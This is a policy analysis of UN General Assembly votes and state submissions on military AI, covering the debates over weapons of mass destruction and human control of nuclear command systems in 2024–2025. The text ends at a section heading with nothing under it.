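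### The vote and the objections to single paragraphs

The Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstaining. The Plenary voted on most of the Committee's texts on 2 December but postponed five, including this one, for a review of their costs. It adopted this draft on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Three other postponed drafts, including one on nuclear-weapon-free zones, also received between six and nine fewer votes in favour than in the Committee, which is further evidence that the smaller majority had nothing to do with AI.

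Russia, Iran and Israel had asked for the votes, including those on 13 single paragraphs. Results listed by Reaching Critical Will give a good idea of what the doubters disliked:

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law | 141–0–14 |
| Preambular 2 | Meaning of "responsible application" | 146–2–8 |
| Preambular 8 | List of risks | 146–1–10 |
| Preambular 9 | Safeguards and human control | 146–2–9 |
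| Operative 1 | International law | 142–0–15 |
| Operative 5 | Exchanges on responsible application | 143–2–11 |
| Operative 6 | Help for developing countries | 143–2–10 |
| Operative 7 | States' views and a report | 144–2–11 |
| Operative 8 | Views of outside organisations | 144–1–9 |

Nobody voted against the other four (preambular 5, 14 and 15, and operative 2). The word "responsible" appears in four of the 13 paragraphs, and each of those drew two votes against. They include the promise to help poorer countries with "responsible artificial intelligence", even though help for poorer countries is normally the least contested kind of text at the UN. Of the nine paragraphs without the word, only the request for a report drew as many votes against. The tallies do not include names, but the two opponents were presumably Russia and North Korea.

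This would fit Russia's position on outer space. Acheson recorded that in the same session Russia attacked the idea of "responsible behaviour" there as "outright damaging". A government can see the word "responsible" as a way for rivals to set a standard and then declare others irresponsible. That suspicion had some basis here, because the standard came from summits to which Russia was not invited, though the draft defined "responsible" in terms that most governments would accept whoever proposed them.

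Russia explained its general position most fully when it voted against the autonomous weapons text that week. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the Russian delegate argued that the Geneva experts were the only suitable forum, that a parallel discussion in New York would undermine them, and that existing law was sufficient. He also complained that the sponsors focused on the dangers and ignored the possibility that such weapons would make fewer mistakes than people.

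These arguments are weaker against resolution 79/239. The Geneva experts do not deal with intelligence software or missile warning, so there was little for a new discussion to undermine. The Dutch and South Korean draft also has a paragraph on benefits, and it proposes no new law. Acheson pointed out that Russia had said in the debate on space weapons that states must not limit themselves to reaffirming existing law. Russia also did not reject discussion altogether. In 2025 it submitted its views under the resolution it had opposed, and said it wanted further substantive discussion "at the relevant international venues".

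Iran joined in asking for the votes and then abstained. It had endorsed neither summit document, and it probably shared some of Russia's dislike of terms that others had written, but not strongly enough to vote no.

The paragraphs on international law had the most abstentions. India (2024) voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on both legal paragraphs because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, does not accept obligations from human rights law there, and considers human rights law outside the First Committee's remit. This is an old dispute about law in wartime and would have come up without AI.

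### The sponsors and the United States

The Dutch delegate said that the sponsors wanted a "balanced and inclusive approach" with room for as many views as possible, and that the Secretary-General's report would lay the foundation for more detailed work. This supports starting with procedure, since many smaller states had attended no summit, and governments that had never stated a position on military AI could support a request for their own views.

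Another 43 states joined the original sponsors, bringing the total to 65, according to the UN General Assembly. The new sponsors included Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) sponsored the text. India voted for it, and China and Israel neither opposed it nor abstained. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

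The resolution's wording explains why the United States supported it. The United States had been promoting "responsible" military AI since its own 2023 declaration, and the resolution brought much of the same language to a far larger group of states. It also created no new legal duty and did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This suited an administration that wanted to shape military AI without accepting binding limits. The next administration opposed the successor text, resolution 80/58, in 2025.

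### Did silence about the gravest uses win the votes?

Defenders of texts like this one often argue that a broad resolution wins a large majority because it leaves out the most dangerous uses, which can be added later. The other votes of 2024 allow a rough test of this argument, since the same states were voting within the same week or two.

| Draft in 2024 | Committee vote |
|---|---|
| Keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | Without a vote |
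| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | Without a vote |
| AI in the military domain | 165–2–6 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 161–3–13 |
| Weapons of mass destruction in outer space | 159–5–6 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 120–50–12 |
| Convention banning the use of nuclear weapons | 118–51–12 |

Drafts received less support when they asked nuclear-armed states to change how they handle their arsenals. India's text on "reducing nuclear danger", which asks them to take weapons off high alert, had 50 votes against it. Mentioning weapons of mass destruction clearly did not put states off. They adopted one text on terrorists and such weapons and another on biological weapons without a vote, and the text on weapons of mass destruction in space did almost as well as the one on AI. The result on autonomous weapons shows that singling out a controversial technology also lost little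 support.

The defence is therefore partly reasonable for nuclear command. A firm demand for human control over launches might have lost the sponsors dozens of votes. But a preambular sentence like the one from Seoul would have been much milder than India's demand, and three nuclear-armed states had already accepted its substance. It would probably have added some abstentions and still left a majority well above 100, though the sponsors would have had to weigh the sentence against the possible loss of China's support.

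The case for leaving out biological and chemical weapons is weak. A line expressing concern that AI could help terrorists or states make them would have required nothing new of governments that had joined the conventions, and the Committee approved stronger statements on both threats without a vote that autumn. The line might have blurred the boundary between military and civilian AI, which some delegations wanted to protect, but it is hard to see whose vote the resolution would have lost.

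## What states told the Secretary-General in 2025 about AI and weapons of mass destruction

Resolution 79/239 invited governments to comment on military AI but did not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Of the 31 governments that replied in time for the Secretary-General's report, 17 wrote about these weapons, most of them in a sentence or two. Their replies are a better guide to national views than any resolution, because no government had to negotiate its text with the others.

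The UN General Assembly received the Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, in June 2025. Palayer and Bruun note that it was his first on military AI. The first 14 of its 151 pages contain his summary of states' views and his conclusions, and the rest contain the replies.

### Who replied

The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and published the replies it had received by 11 April.

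| Who replied | Number |
|---|---|
| States | 31 |
| Regional bodies (the European Union and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) | 2 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | 1 |
| Civil society groups | 12 |
| Research institutions, including the UN's own disarmament research institute | 3 |
| Companies (Microsoft) | 1 |
| Total | 50 |

Neither the OPCW nor the International Atomic Energy Agency is on the list, although their inspectors are among those who know most about how AI might help monitor chemical and nuclear programmes.

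Thirty-one states replied, about one in six UN members. Fifteen were European, nine were from Asia and the Middle East, and five were from Latin America. Egypt was the only African state to reply, and New Zealand was the only one from the Pacific.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The report contains no reply from the United States or North Korea. The United States had sponsored the resolution the previous autumn, but a new administration took office three weeks before the invitation went out. The printed report omits late submissions, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps in its online library.

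### How many states raised each subject

In his summary the Secretary-General wrote that "several States" held this or that view, without giving numbers. The table below gives them. It counts a state under a subject only if the state's own reply connects AI to the weapons concerned, on these rules:

- For human control, the state had to ask for it, promise it or endorse it specifically for nuclear weapons.
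- For other nuclear effects, it had to name nuclear weapons and describe an effect. A general warning about escalation was not enough.
- For biological and chemical weapons, it had to name them. "Weapons of mass destruction" was not enough.
- For non-state actors, it had to mention them, or terrorists or criminals, as possible owners of weapons of mass destruction.
- For verification, it had to write that AI could help to monitor arms control agreements or find banned weapons programmes.

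| Subject | States (of 31) | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons | 9 | Chile, Greece, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Other nuclear effects of AI | 5 | Egypt, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Pakistan |
| Biological weapons | 8 | Austria, France, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, Serbia, South Korea, Switzerland |
| Chemical weapons | 6 | France, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, Serbia, South Korea |
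| Acquisition by non-state actors | 4 | Chile, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| AI as an aid to verification | 8 | Austria, Chile, France, Germany, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

Another reader's counts might differ from some of these by one or two. Austria and Germany wrote of "malicious" or "malign" actors, probably meaning terrorists, and counting both states would raise the fifth row to six. Serbia only listed "nuclear, chemical and biological means" among the things AI might be combined with. Italy mentioned weapons of mass destruction as a class, so it appears in no row. Norway wrote about verification without naming any such weapons.

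South Korea appears in five of the six rows and the Netherlands in three. These two governments had written a resolution that did not mention weapons of mass destruction, yet both raised the subject on their own initiative four months after the resolution was adopted. This is further evidence that they had left it out on purpose.

Eight states expressed concern that AI could help to spread weapons of mass destruction, or at least accepted that it might: Austria, Chile, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Five of them were also concerned about how states that already have such weapons might use AI. Chile, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea called for human control over nuclear weapons, and Germany warned about AI in nuclear command.

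### Human control over nuclear weapons

South Korea made the fullest version of the demand, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Chile used almost the same words. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had introduced this wording in a 2022 commitment, and the Seoul summit had repeated it. Japan welcomed the three states' commitment and asked the other nuclear-weapon states to make the same one.

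New Zealand and Indonesia used different wording, asking for "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems until states eliminate them. New Zealand attributed this wording to the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

The word "informing" extends South Korea's wording to missile warnings, but it is much less clear whether "control over nuclear weapons" covers them. Greece avoided this ambiguity by naming AI in "decision support systems for the use of nuclear weapons" as one of the most alarming possibilities in the field.

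The United Kingdom was the only nuclear-armed state to make a promise about its own arsenal. It said it would ensure that "human political control of its nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Political control usually means that elected leaders decide, so a prime minister misled by faulty software would still be exercising it. The British government had accepted the broader formula three years earlier but did not repeat it here.

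Pakistan supported human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle, but did not describe its own arrangements. The other five nuclear-armed states that replied did not mention nuclear weapons.

### Escalation and threats to nuclear forces

Pakistan also gave the most detailed account of nuclear danger of any state in the annexes. It argued that deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgement, so handing part of the process to machines raises the risk of automated or accidental escalation.

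Pakistan warned that AI could threaten a country's second-strike forces, the submarines and mobile missiles it relies on to retaliate. The Secretary-General's science reports had left out this danger. Pakistan said that using AI in intelligence and surveillance could give a state a "false sense of confidence" that it could carry out a successful first strike.

The word "false" matters because, on Pakistan's argument, a leader's belief that AI can find hidden submarines may be dangerous even if it cannot. Most discussion of this problem is about whether AI will be able to find them, which is uncertain. A government might attack because software reported the positions of an enemy's launchers with 95 per cent confidence, and the attack could be disastrous if that figure was wrong. The enemy, knowing that such software exists, might fire its missiles before it loses them.

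Pakistan was also concerned that AI in conventional forces could start a nuclear crisis. If two nuclear-armed neighbours automate their responses along a tense border, a clash could escalate before leaders can stop it, and it could damage equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. This can happen even if neither side has put AI into its nuclear command system, so a promise of human control over launches would not prevent it.

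Limits on such technology would suit Pakistan, which faces a larger neighbour with more satellites and more money for software. That is a reason to read its proposals with care, but the mechanism it describes would apply equally to other pairs of rivals.

It proposed that states negotiate three measures: a commitment to keep human judgement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, a ban on using AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems, and restraint in deploying AI that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. All would be hard to verify. Inspectors cannot easily check, for example, what a cyber unit intends to do with a program. A ban on interfering with nuclear command systems may be useful even without verification, because every nuclear-armed state has reason to fear that an enemy that loses contact with its weapons will panic.

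The other four states that addressed this subject wrote far less. Germany said that AI in nuclear command might have "serious repercussions for strategic stability or nuclear escalation", and that the scientific and political debate about it was still at an early stage. Egypt warned that more autonomous nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles would create "unknown risks". Greece asked for cybersecurity safeguards to prevent unintended escalation. Indonesia expected AI to increase the risk of nuclear use, whether deliberate or accidental. It also listed better anti-submarine sensing among the capabilities that could affect the strategic balance, which is similar to Pakistan's point about second-strike forces.

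None of the 31 governments wrote that any country had already put AI into its nuclear command system. They discussed this as a possibility, and the states that could have said whether it had happened did not say.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Germany, which had held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin in June 2024, was the most specific on biology. It described three dangers:

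- Large language models could spread knowledge that helps people to develop, produce or use biological and chemical weapons.
- AI combined with synthetic biology could help someone to design harmful proteins that escape detection because their DNA sequence has changed.
- Someone could use AI to analyse human genome data and develop a weapon against a particular ethnic group.

Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. A redesigned version of a dangerous protein might be just as harmful but have a sequence that matches nothing on the list. Germany cited AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape, although designing a new protein also requires other tools. Six months later, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past several companies' screening software, and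 that the software caught most of them after it was improved.

The ethnic weapon is far more speculative than the other two dangers. Most human genetic variation is within populations, not between them, so a pathogen that harmed only one group would be extremely hard to make, with or without AI. Listing it alongside the other two dangers makes them look more speculative than they are.

Austria focused on people without training. It wrote that language models provide "expertise at the push of a button" and could help malicious actors make weapons. Its examples ranged from printed gun parts to modified pathogens. It also said that if easily available knowledge makes weapons programmes smaller, they will be harder to detect and prevent. No other government made this point, and it is a good one, because intelligence services have traditionally looked for buildings, purchases and groups of specialists,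 and a smaller programme needs fewer of them.

New Zealand based its answer on the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which ban any agent meant for hostile use, not just those on a list. Lawyers call this principle the general-purpose criterion. The bans therefore cover biological and chemical weapons designed with AI, including newly invented molecules, and New Zealand correctly concluded that "AI must not be used to this end".

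The Netherlands addressed non-state actors most directly, fearing that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "more accessible" to terrorist organisations, organised crime and similar groups. Chile, Japan and South Korea expressed a similar concern in wording close to that of the Seoul blueprint. The United Kingdom mentioned only "novel weapons" in the hands of states and non-state actors, although its AI Security Institute tests how well models can help with biological and chemical weapons.

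Every state that discussed chemical weapons also discussed biological ones, while Austria and Switzerland mentioned biological weapons but not chemical ones. Governments may regard biological weapons as the greater danger because pathogens, unlike nerve agents, can spread. But the best-known experiment in this field, in which a drug-discovery model proposed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022, was about chemistry, and no government mentioned it. No state that warned about biological or chemical weapons cited a test or an incident to support the warning.

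By writing about language models, Austria and Germany ignored the resolution's exclusion of civilian AI, and the UN printed what they sent.

### Autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction

None of the 31 states described AI-enabled weapons as weapons of mass destruction in themselves. Egypt called lethal autonomous weapons the most pressing threat from military AI, and Mexico gave them the longest part of its reply, but neither compared them to nuclear weapons.

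The claim does appear elsewhere in the annexes. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert group that the Netherlands launched at the 2023 summit, wrote that swarms of anti-personnel devices could create "a new category of weapons of mass destruction". It did not say how large a swarm would have to be. Some of its members also called the use of AI in nuclear command a red line.

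The resolution had asked for views on fields other than lethal autonomous weapons, so states had a reason to leave out swarms. The absence of the claim is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in an open debate. But Egypt and Mexico wrote about autonomous weapons anyway, so they could have made the comparison.

### AI as an aid to verification

Eight governments thought AI could help check compliance with arms control agreements, nearly as many as asked for human control over nuclear weapons. Chile, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom made the point in general terms, while the other four gave examples.

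France suggested that AI could help to detect secret launches, changes at weapons production sites and tests of chemical and biological weapons. South Korea wrote that the International Atomic Energy Agency could use AI to sort data and find outliers in its inspections, and that AI could detect early signs of chemical or biological attacks and attempts to evade sanctions. Austria proposed using AI to search satellite data and trace the money behind weapons programmes. Germany mentioned bioforensics, which means establishing where a biological agent came from.

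Austria was the most optimistic. It expected AI to make violations "much more difficult to commit", and wrote that parties could then be sure that everyone was complying. It also warned that AI would make weapons programmes smaller and harder to detect. These claims are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different weapons. Missiles and enrichment plants are large and show up on satellite images, so software that compares thousands of images could help a great deal. Satellite images would show little of a few people growing a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory. AI may therefore help inspectors most with the weapons that are already easiest to verify.

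### What the silences mean

Fourteen states did not mention weapons of mass destruction: Argentina, China, El Salvador, Finland, India, Iran, Israel, Lithuania, Mexico, Norway, Russia, Singapore, Spain and Ukraine. The omission is not evidence of opposition.

Mexico's reply of April 2025 does not contain the word "nuclear", yet three months later Mexico began consultations on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Finland, Lithuania, Singapore, Spain and Ukraine had all endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which includes sentences on human control of nuclear weapons and on proliferation, but their replies repeated neither. Finland wrote mainly about cyberattacks and hostile influence campaigns.

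The same caution applies to the nuclear-armed states. France did not mention nuclear weapons, though it had helped to write the 2022 commitment. China asked for weapons systems in general to remain under human control, and for countries not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI. It did not mention the agreement on nuclear decisions that President Xi had reached with President Biden five months earlier. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily promise to keep humans in charge of them. India's main concerns were the law of war, access to technology and the risk that regulation might stigmatize AI.

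Russia wrote that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force, but that states should choose their own form of control and that direct control was not the only option. It also wanted "a human operator or an upper-level control system" to be able to intervene in AI-based weapons. An upper-level control system could be another machine. That standard would be weaker than the one other nuclear-armed states had accepted if Russia applied it to nuclear weapons, but nothing in the reply shows that Russia would do so.

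In its short reply, Iran rejected the term "responsible application" as too subjective and proposed "peaceful application" instead. This supports the view that Iran abstained on the resolution in 2024 partly because it disliked the word "responsible".

A state may also mention a subject without its officials having studied it, because diplomats with two months to write a submission and many other tasks often copy sentences that their ministers have already approved. Of the nine states that favoured human control over nuclear weapons, Chile, Japan and South Korea used the 2022 formula, and Indonesia and New Zealand used a shared phrase. On non-state actors, only the Netherlands seems to have written its own sentence. The repeated wording is still useful to anyone drafting a resolution, because it shows what several governments can accept.

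The sample is also weak because states chose whether to answer. Those with an established policy on military AI were the most likely to answer, and many of them had attended the summits. The counts therefore describe 31 interested governments and cannot be scaled up to the whole Assembly. They are minimum figures for those governments' concerns, because the UN did not ask specifically about weapons of mass destruction.

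### What the Secretary-General made of the replies

In the UN General Assembly document, the Secretary-General summarizes states' views separately from his own conclusions, and devotes two paragraphs to weapons of mass destruction in each part.

The Secretary-General wrote that only the elimination of nuclear weapons would remove the risk. He urged all states that possess them to agree that, until then, "any decision on nuclear use be made by humans, not machines". This is stronger than his summary in that he addressed all nine nuclear-armed states directly and asked them to agree.

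The Secretary-General's recommendation is weaker in another way, because it covers only the decision itself. In his summary, he also referred to the commitment on all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and to states' concern about AI in nuclear command systems. A government could accept the recommendation in full and still let AI judge whether missiles were on their way, a danger his 2024 science report had described.

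The Secretary-General may have chosen the narrower wording because more states could accept it. The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, more than half of the nuclear-armed states, were already close to his position, having all supported human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in some form. A demand that also covered warning and intelligence would have raised much harder questions about systems that these states keep secret. But an agreement that required little change from these states would also have reduced the danger less.

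The Secretary-General's summary and conclusions do not mention Pakistan's warning about second-strike forces. The summary refers only briefly to "strategic stability and escalation", so a delegate reading it would not learn that one state had explained how AI might encourage a first strike.

On biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, the Secretary-General went further than most of the replies. He wrote that AI "can lower the barrier" for states and non-state actors to develop or acquire them, while most governments had written that it "could" or "may". Austria was an exception, and its wording is very close to his. He also named chemical weapons, which his summary of states' views does not mention.

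He urged states to meet their existing treaty obligations, evaluate systematically how AI affects those treaties and prepare for the consequences, but he did not say who should do the evaluating. The OPCW has scientific advisers who can do this for chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still had no comparable body, although governments were more worried about biological weapons.

The Secretary-General left verification out of his conclusions, although eight states had raised it and he had mentioned it in his summary. He wrote instead about transparency and confidence-building measures, mainly at the regional level. This was a missed opportunity, because helping inspectors was one of the few uses of AI in this field that nobody had objected to.

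He also warned that the line between civilian and military AI was blurring. His example was armed forces adopting civilian products, not private groups using them to make weapons, so he did not connect the warning to his discussion of non-state actors one paragraph earlier.

In September 2025 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions, according to *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

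### Where the talks should continue

In their replies, states wrote almost as much about forums for discussing AI as about weapons. Singapore favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join and that usually meets over several years. Egypt wanted a single UN process for all military AI, and France thought the First Committee might be a suitable place for it. Russia opposed any new forum and preferred the Disarmament Commission and the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

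Pakistan proposed dividing the work among four forums. The Geneva experts would keep the humanitarian questions, the Disarmament Commission would write guidelines, and the First Committee would review regular reports on military AI. The nuclear questions would go to the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan had already proposed a new agenda item on AI in 2023. Pakistan praised the Conference for its consensus rule, which it said protects every state's vital security interests.

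That plan makes some sense because all nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference and most UN members have no nuclear command system to discuss. But the consensus rule is the reason the Conference has produced nothing for so long. Pakistan itself has used the rule since 2009 to block talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Any state that disliked limits on AI in nuclear forces could do the same. A process in the General Assembly could at least reach a decision, though the nuclear-armed states might ignore it.

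The Secretary-General sided with those who wanted a new process, although not all the replies supported one and he had recorded the view that a new UN process would be inappropriate at that time. He recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps that autumn towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with military AI comprehensively. He did not specify its name, location or timetable, or say whether it would cover nuclear weapons or leave them to the Conference on Disarmament, as Pakistan wished.

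The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General much less than he had asked for. In resolution 80/58, it convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with his observations and conclusions as the starting point. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, scheduled the exchanges for June 2026.

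## The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

In June 2025 the Secretary-General urged the nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That December the General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution 80/23, which goes further by covering the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

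### How nuclear command works and where AI could enter

RSIS, an institute of international studies in Singapore, describes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a network of systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out orders. Each nuclear-armed state arranges these systems differently and keeps most of the details secret. The American system is the best documented. In a missile attack on the United States, events would roughly follow the first four rows of this table. The work in the last row goes on all the time.

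| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles | Tell a missile from sunlight, a space launch or a faulty sensor |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real | Combine the data and estimate how likely an attack is |
| Decision | The president talks to advisers and chooses from prepared plans | Summarise the situation, suggest or rank options |
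| Order | Officers send a coded message, which crews check before they launch | Route the message around damaged links |
| Force management | Staff keep track of the weapons, update targets and guard against unauthorised use | Revise target lists, plan maintenance, spot intruders |

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half as long. After officers had detected and assessed the attack, the president might have only a few minutes to decide. Software that sorted the signals faster could give the president more time, but it could also leave less time if both sides automated and each expected the other to act sooner.

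Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, and they caused false alarms long before modern AI. In 1979 a training exercise appeared on the screens of the American warning centre as a real Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. Those computers followed rules that programmers had written. RSIS uses "AI" to mean systems that learn from large amounts of data, which can fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

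Such a system would be hard to train for nuclear warning because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train and test it largely on simulations, and RSIS warns that good results there may not carry over to a real crisis. The rarity of attacks also makes a very accurate system less useful than it sounds. A model that examines 2,000 suspicious signals a year and judges 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still raise two false alarms a year if none of the signals was an attack. An officer would need other evidence to dismiss those two, and might hesitate to overrule software that had been right about the other 1,998.

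The Secretary-General warned in 2024 about corrupted training data, and RSIS adds that an enemy could corrupt the data to make a model miss a particular kind of attack. The secrecy that protects nuclear command would make such tampering harder for outsiders to detect.

It is unclear how far any state has gone. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from the Indian think tank ORF, includes a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources from all three countries show interest in AI for early warning, decision support and targeting. The Russian sources describe AI as already helping with everyday decisions and combat management, and mention retaliation planning as a further use. Some Chinese experts worry about relying on AI too much. The comparison covers what people in these countries write about AI, which may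 differ from what their armed forces have installed.

### The preamble

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is less than two pages long and has nine preambular and four operative paragraphs. The Assembly first reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is "the only absolute guarantee" against their use.

The Assembly then recalls paragraph 58 of the document that its first special session on disarmament adopted by consensus in 1978. According to that paragraph, all states should consider proposals for avoiding the use of nuclear weapons and preventing nuclear war, "where possible through international agreement". The reference is useful to the sponsors because the paragraph gives states without nuclear weapons grounds to discuss how other states manage theirs, and because the nuclear powers of 1978 accepted it.

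In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for urgent measures to reduce nuclear risk until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and adds that these measures "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". Many non-nuclear states fear that making arsenals safer would become an excuse to keep them permanently. In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly notes that states are building AI into weapons and military support systems, and refers to the 2024 resolution on military AI.

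The next two paragraphs describe the dangers, starting with those to decision-making. AI could reduce human control and oversight, which could lead to "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and less time to respond, especially when deciding whether to launch. That is, leaders might get a false picture of events, perhaps one planted by an enemy, and have too little time to correct it. The result could be the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized" use of nuclear weapons. These terms cover a weapon going off through a malfunction, a leader ordering an attack by mistake, and someone launching one without authority.

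The sixth paragraph lists technical risks: malfunction, intrusion, biases and hallucinations (confident but false outputs). It confusingly refers to "automation biases" that affect training data and the design of algorithms, although the term normally means people's tendency to trust a machine too much. That tendency matters most in the officer reading the screen, whom the paragraph does not mention.

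Two paragraphs then take note of existing promises. One cites the November 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other cites the broader commitment that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022, but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom. This may be because the new American administration had not yet repeated the commitment when Mexico was writing the draft.

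In the final preambular paragraph, the Assembly says AI could improve the verification, transparency and irreversibility of disarmament. It wants states to explore this fully. The paragraph does not mention another possible benefit, that AI might make warning systems more accurate.

### The four operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until states eliminate nuclear weapons. This wording implies that some systems will contain AI, and the paragraph does not ban it from nuclear command.

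The Assembly also does not define "control" or "oversight", which can differ greatly. An officer who must turn a key to launch a missile has control over the launch, while an officer who supervises an automatic radar and can correct its errors has oversight of it, even though the radar makes thousands of small decisions without the officer's approval. The text requires both for NC3 as a whole but does not specify how much of each should apply to a warning satellite or a launch order.

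In paragraph 2, the most practical, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines with a commitment that NC3 systems containing AI will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also put these policies into practice and voluntarily tell "relevant forums" how they are doing so, "without prejudice to national security", a condition that lets a government withhold almost anything.

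It is unclear which states paragraph 2 means by "nuclear-weapon States". In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the term covers only the five recognised ones, though India and North Korea also use it for themselves. If paragraph 2 follows the treaty, the Assembly did not ask four of the nine nuclear-armed states for a policy. The Secretary-General had avoided this ambiguity by addressing all states that possess nuclear weapons.

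The promise not to "autonomously initiate" a decision is also limited to how the systems behave. A state could keep an automatic launch mode switched off and still comply. ORF paraphrases the promise as a requirement that the systems not be capable of autonomously initiating a decision, which would limit how engineers build them. The closest historical example of an automatic launch mode is Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before it would work.

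Paragraph 3 stresses the urgent need for "common understandings", confidence-building measures and other steps to keep humans in control. States are to develop these in existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums, within their current mandates. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of the early drafts' ambition on disarmament and on reducing nuclear risks. Egypt added that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" even after Mexico made these concessions. It also objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks already real, and Zimbabwe made the same point.

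### The sponsors and the votes

Mexico tabled the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six are parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in Kiribati. Ten more states later joined as sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. This brought the total to 16, compared with 65 for the 2024 resolution on military AI.

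According to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), the Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association dates the vote to 6 November, but delegates were already explaining their votes on 3 November. The Committee also voted separately on the list of technical risks (94–8–47) and on the agenda item for 2026 (101–7–43). The nuclear-armed states voted as follows:

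| State | Technical risks (preambular 6) | Agenda item (operative 4) | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
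| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for any part of the text, and it did so only on the technical risks. Argentina and Burundi, which have no nuclear weapons, also voted against the whole text. The Plenary adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the Central African Republic as the additional opponent.

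The nuclear resolution received 115 votes in favour in the Committee, 51 fewer than the same session's general resolution on military AI, which received 166. Most of the difference came from allies of the United States. Of NATO's 32 members, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against and the other 29 abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. Among the states usually counted as relying on American nuclear protection, only Australia voted in favour.

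Many of these governments supported the idea of human control. Nine states had asked for it or promised it in their replies to the Secretary-General that spring, but only four of them (Chile, Indonesia, New Zealand and Peru) voted for the resolution.

Still, abstaining was a fairly mild response from NATO members. On the same day, all 29 voted against a broader disarmament text from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that includes Mexico. The 29 included Belgium, Canada and Norway, which are often among the allies most open to disarmament. Belgium and Canada voted to keep the AI subject on the agenda, as did Japan.

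### The complaint that the text neglects AI's benefits

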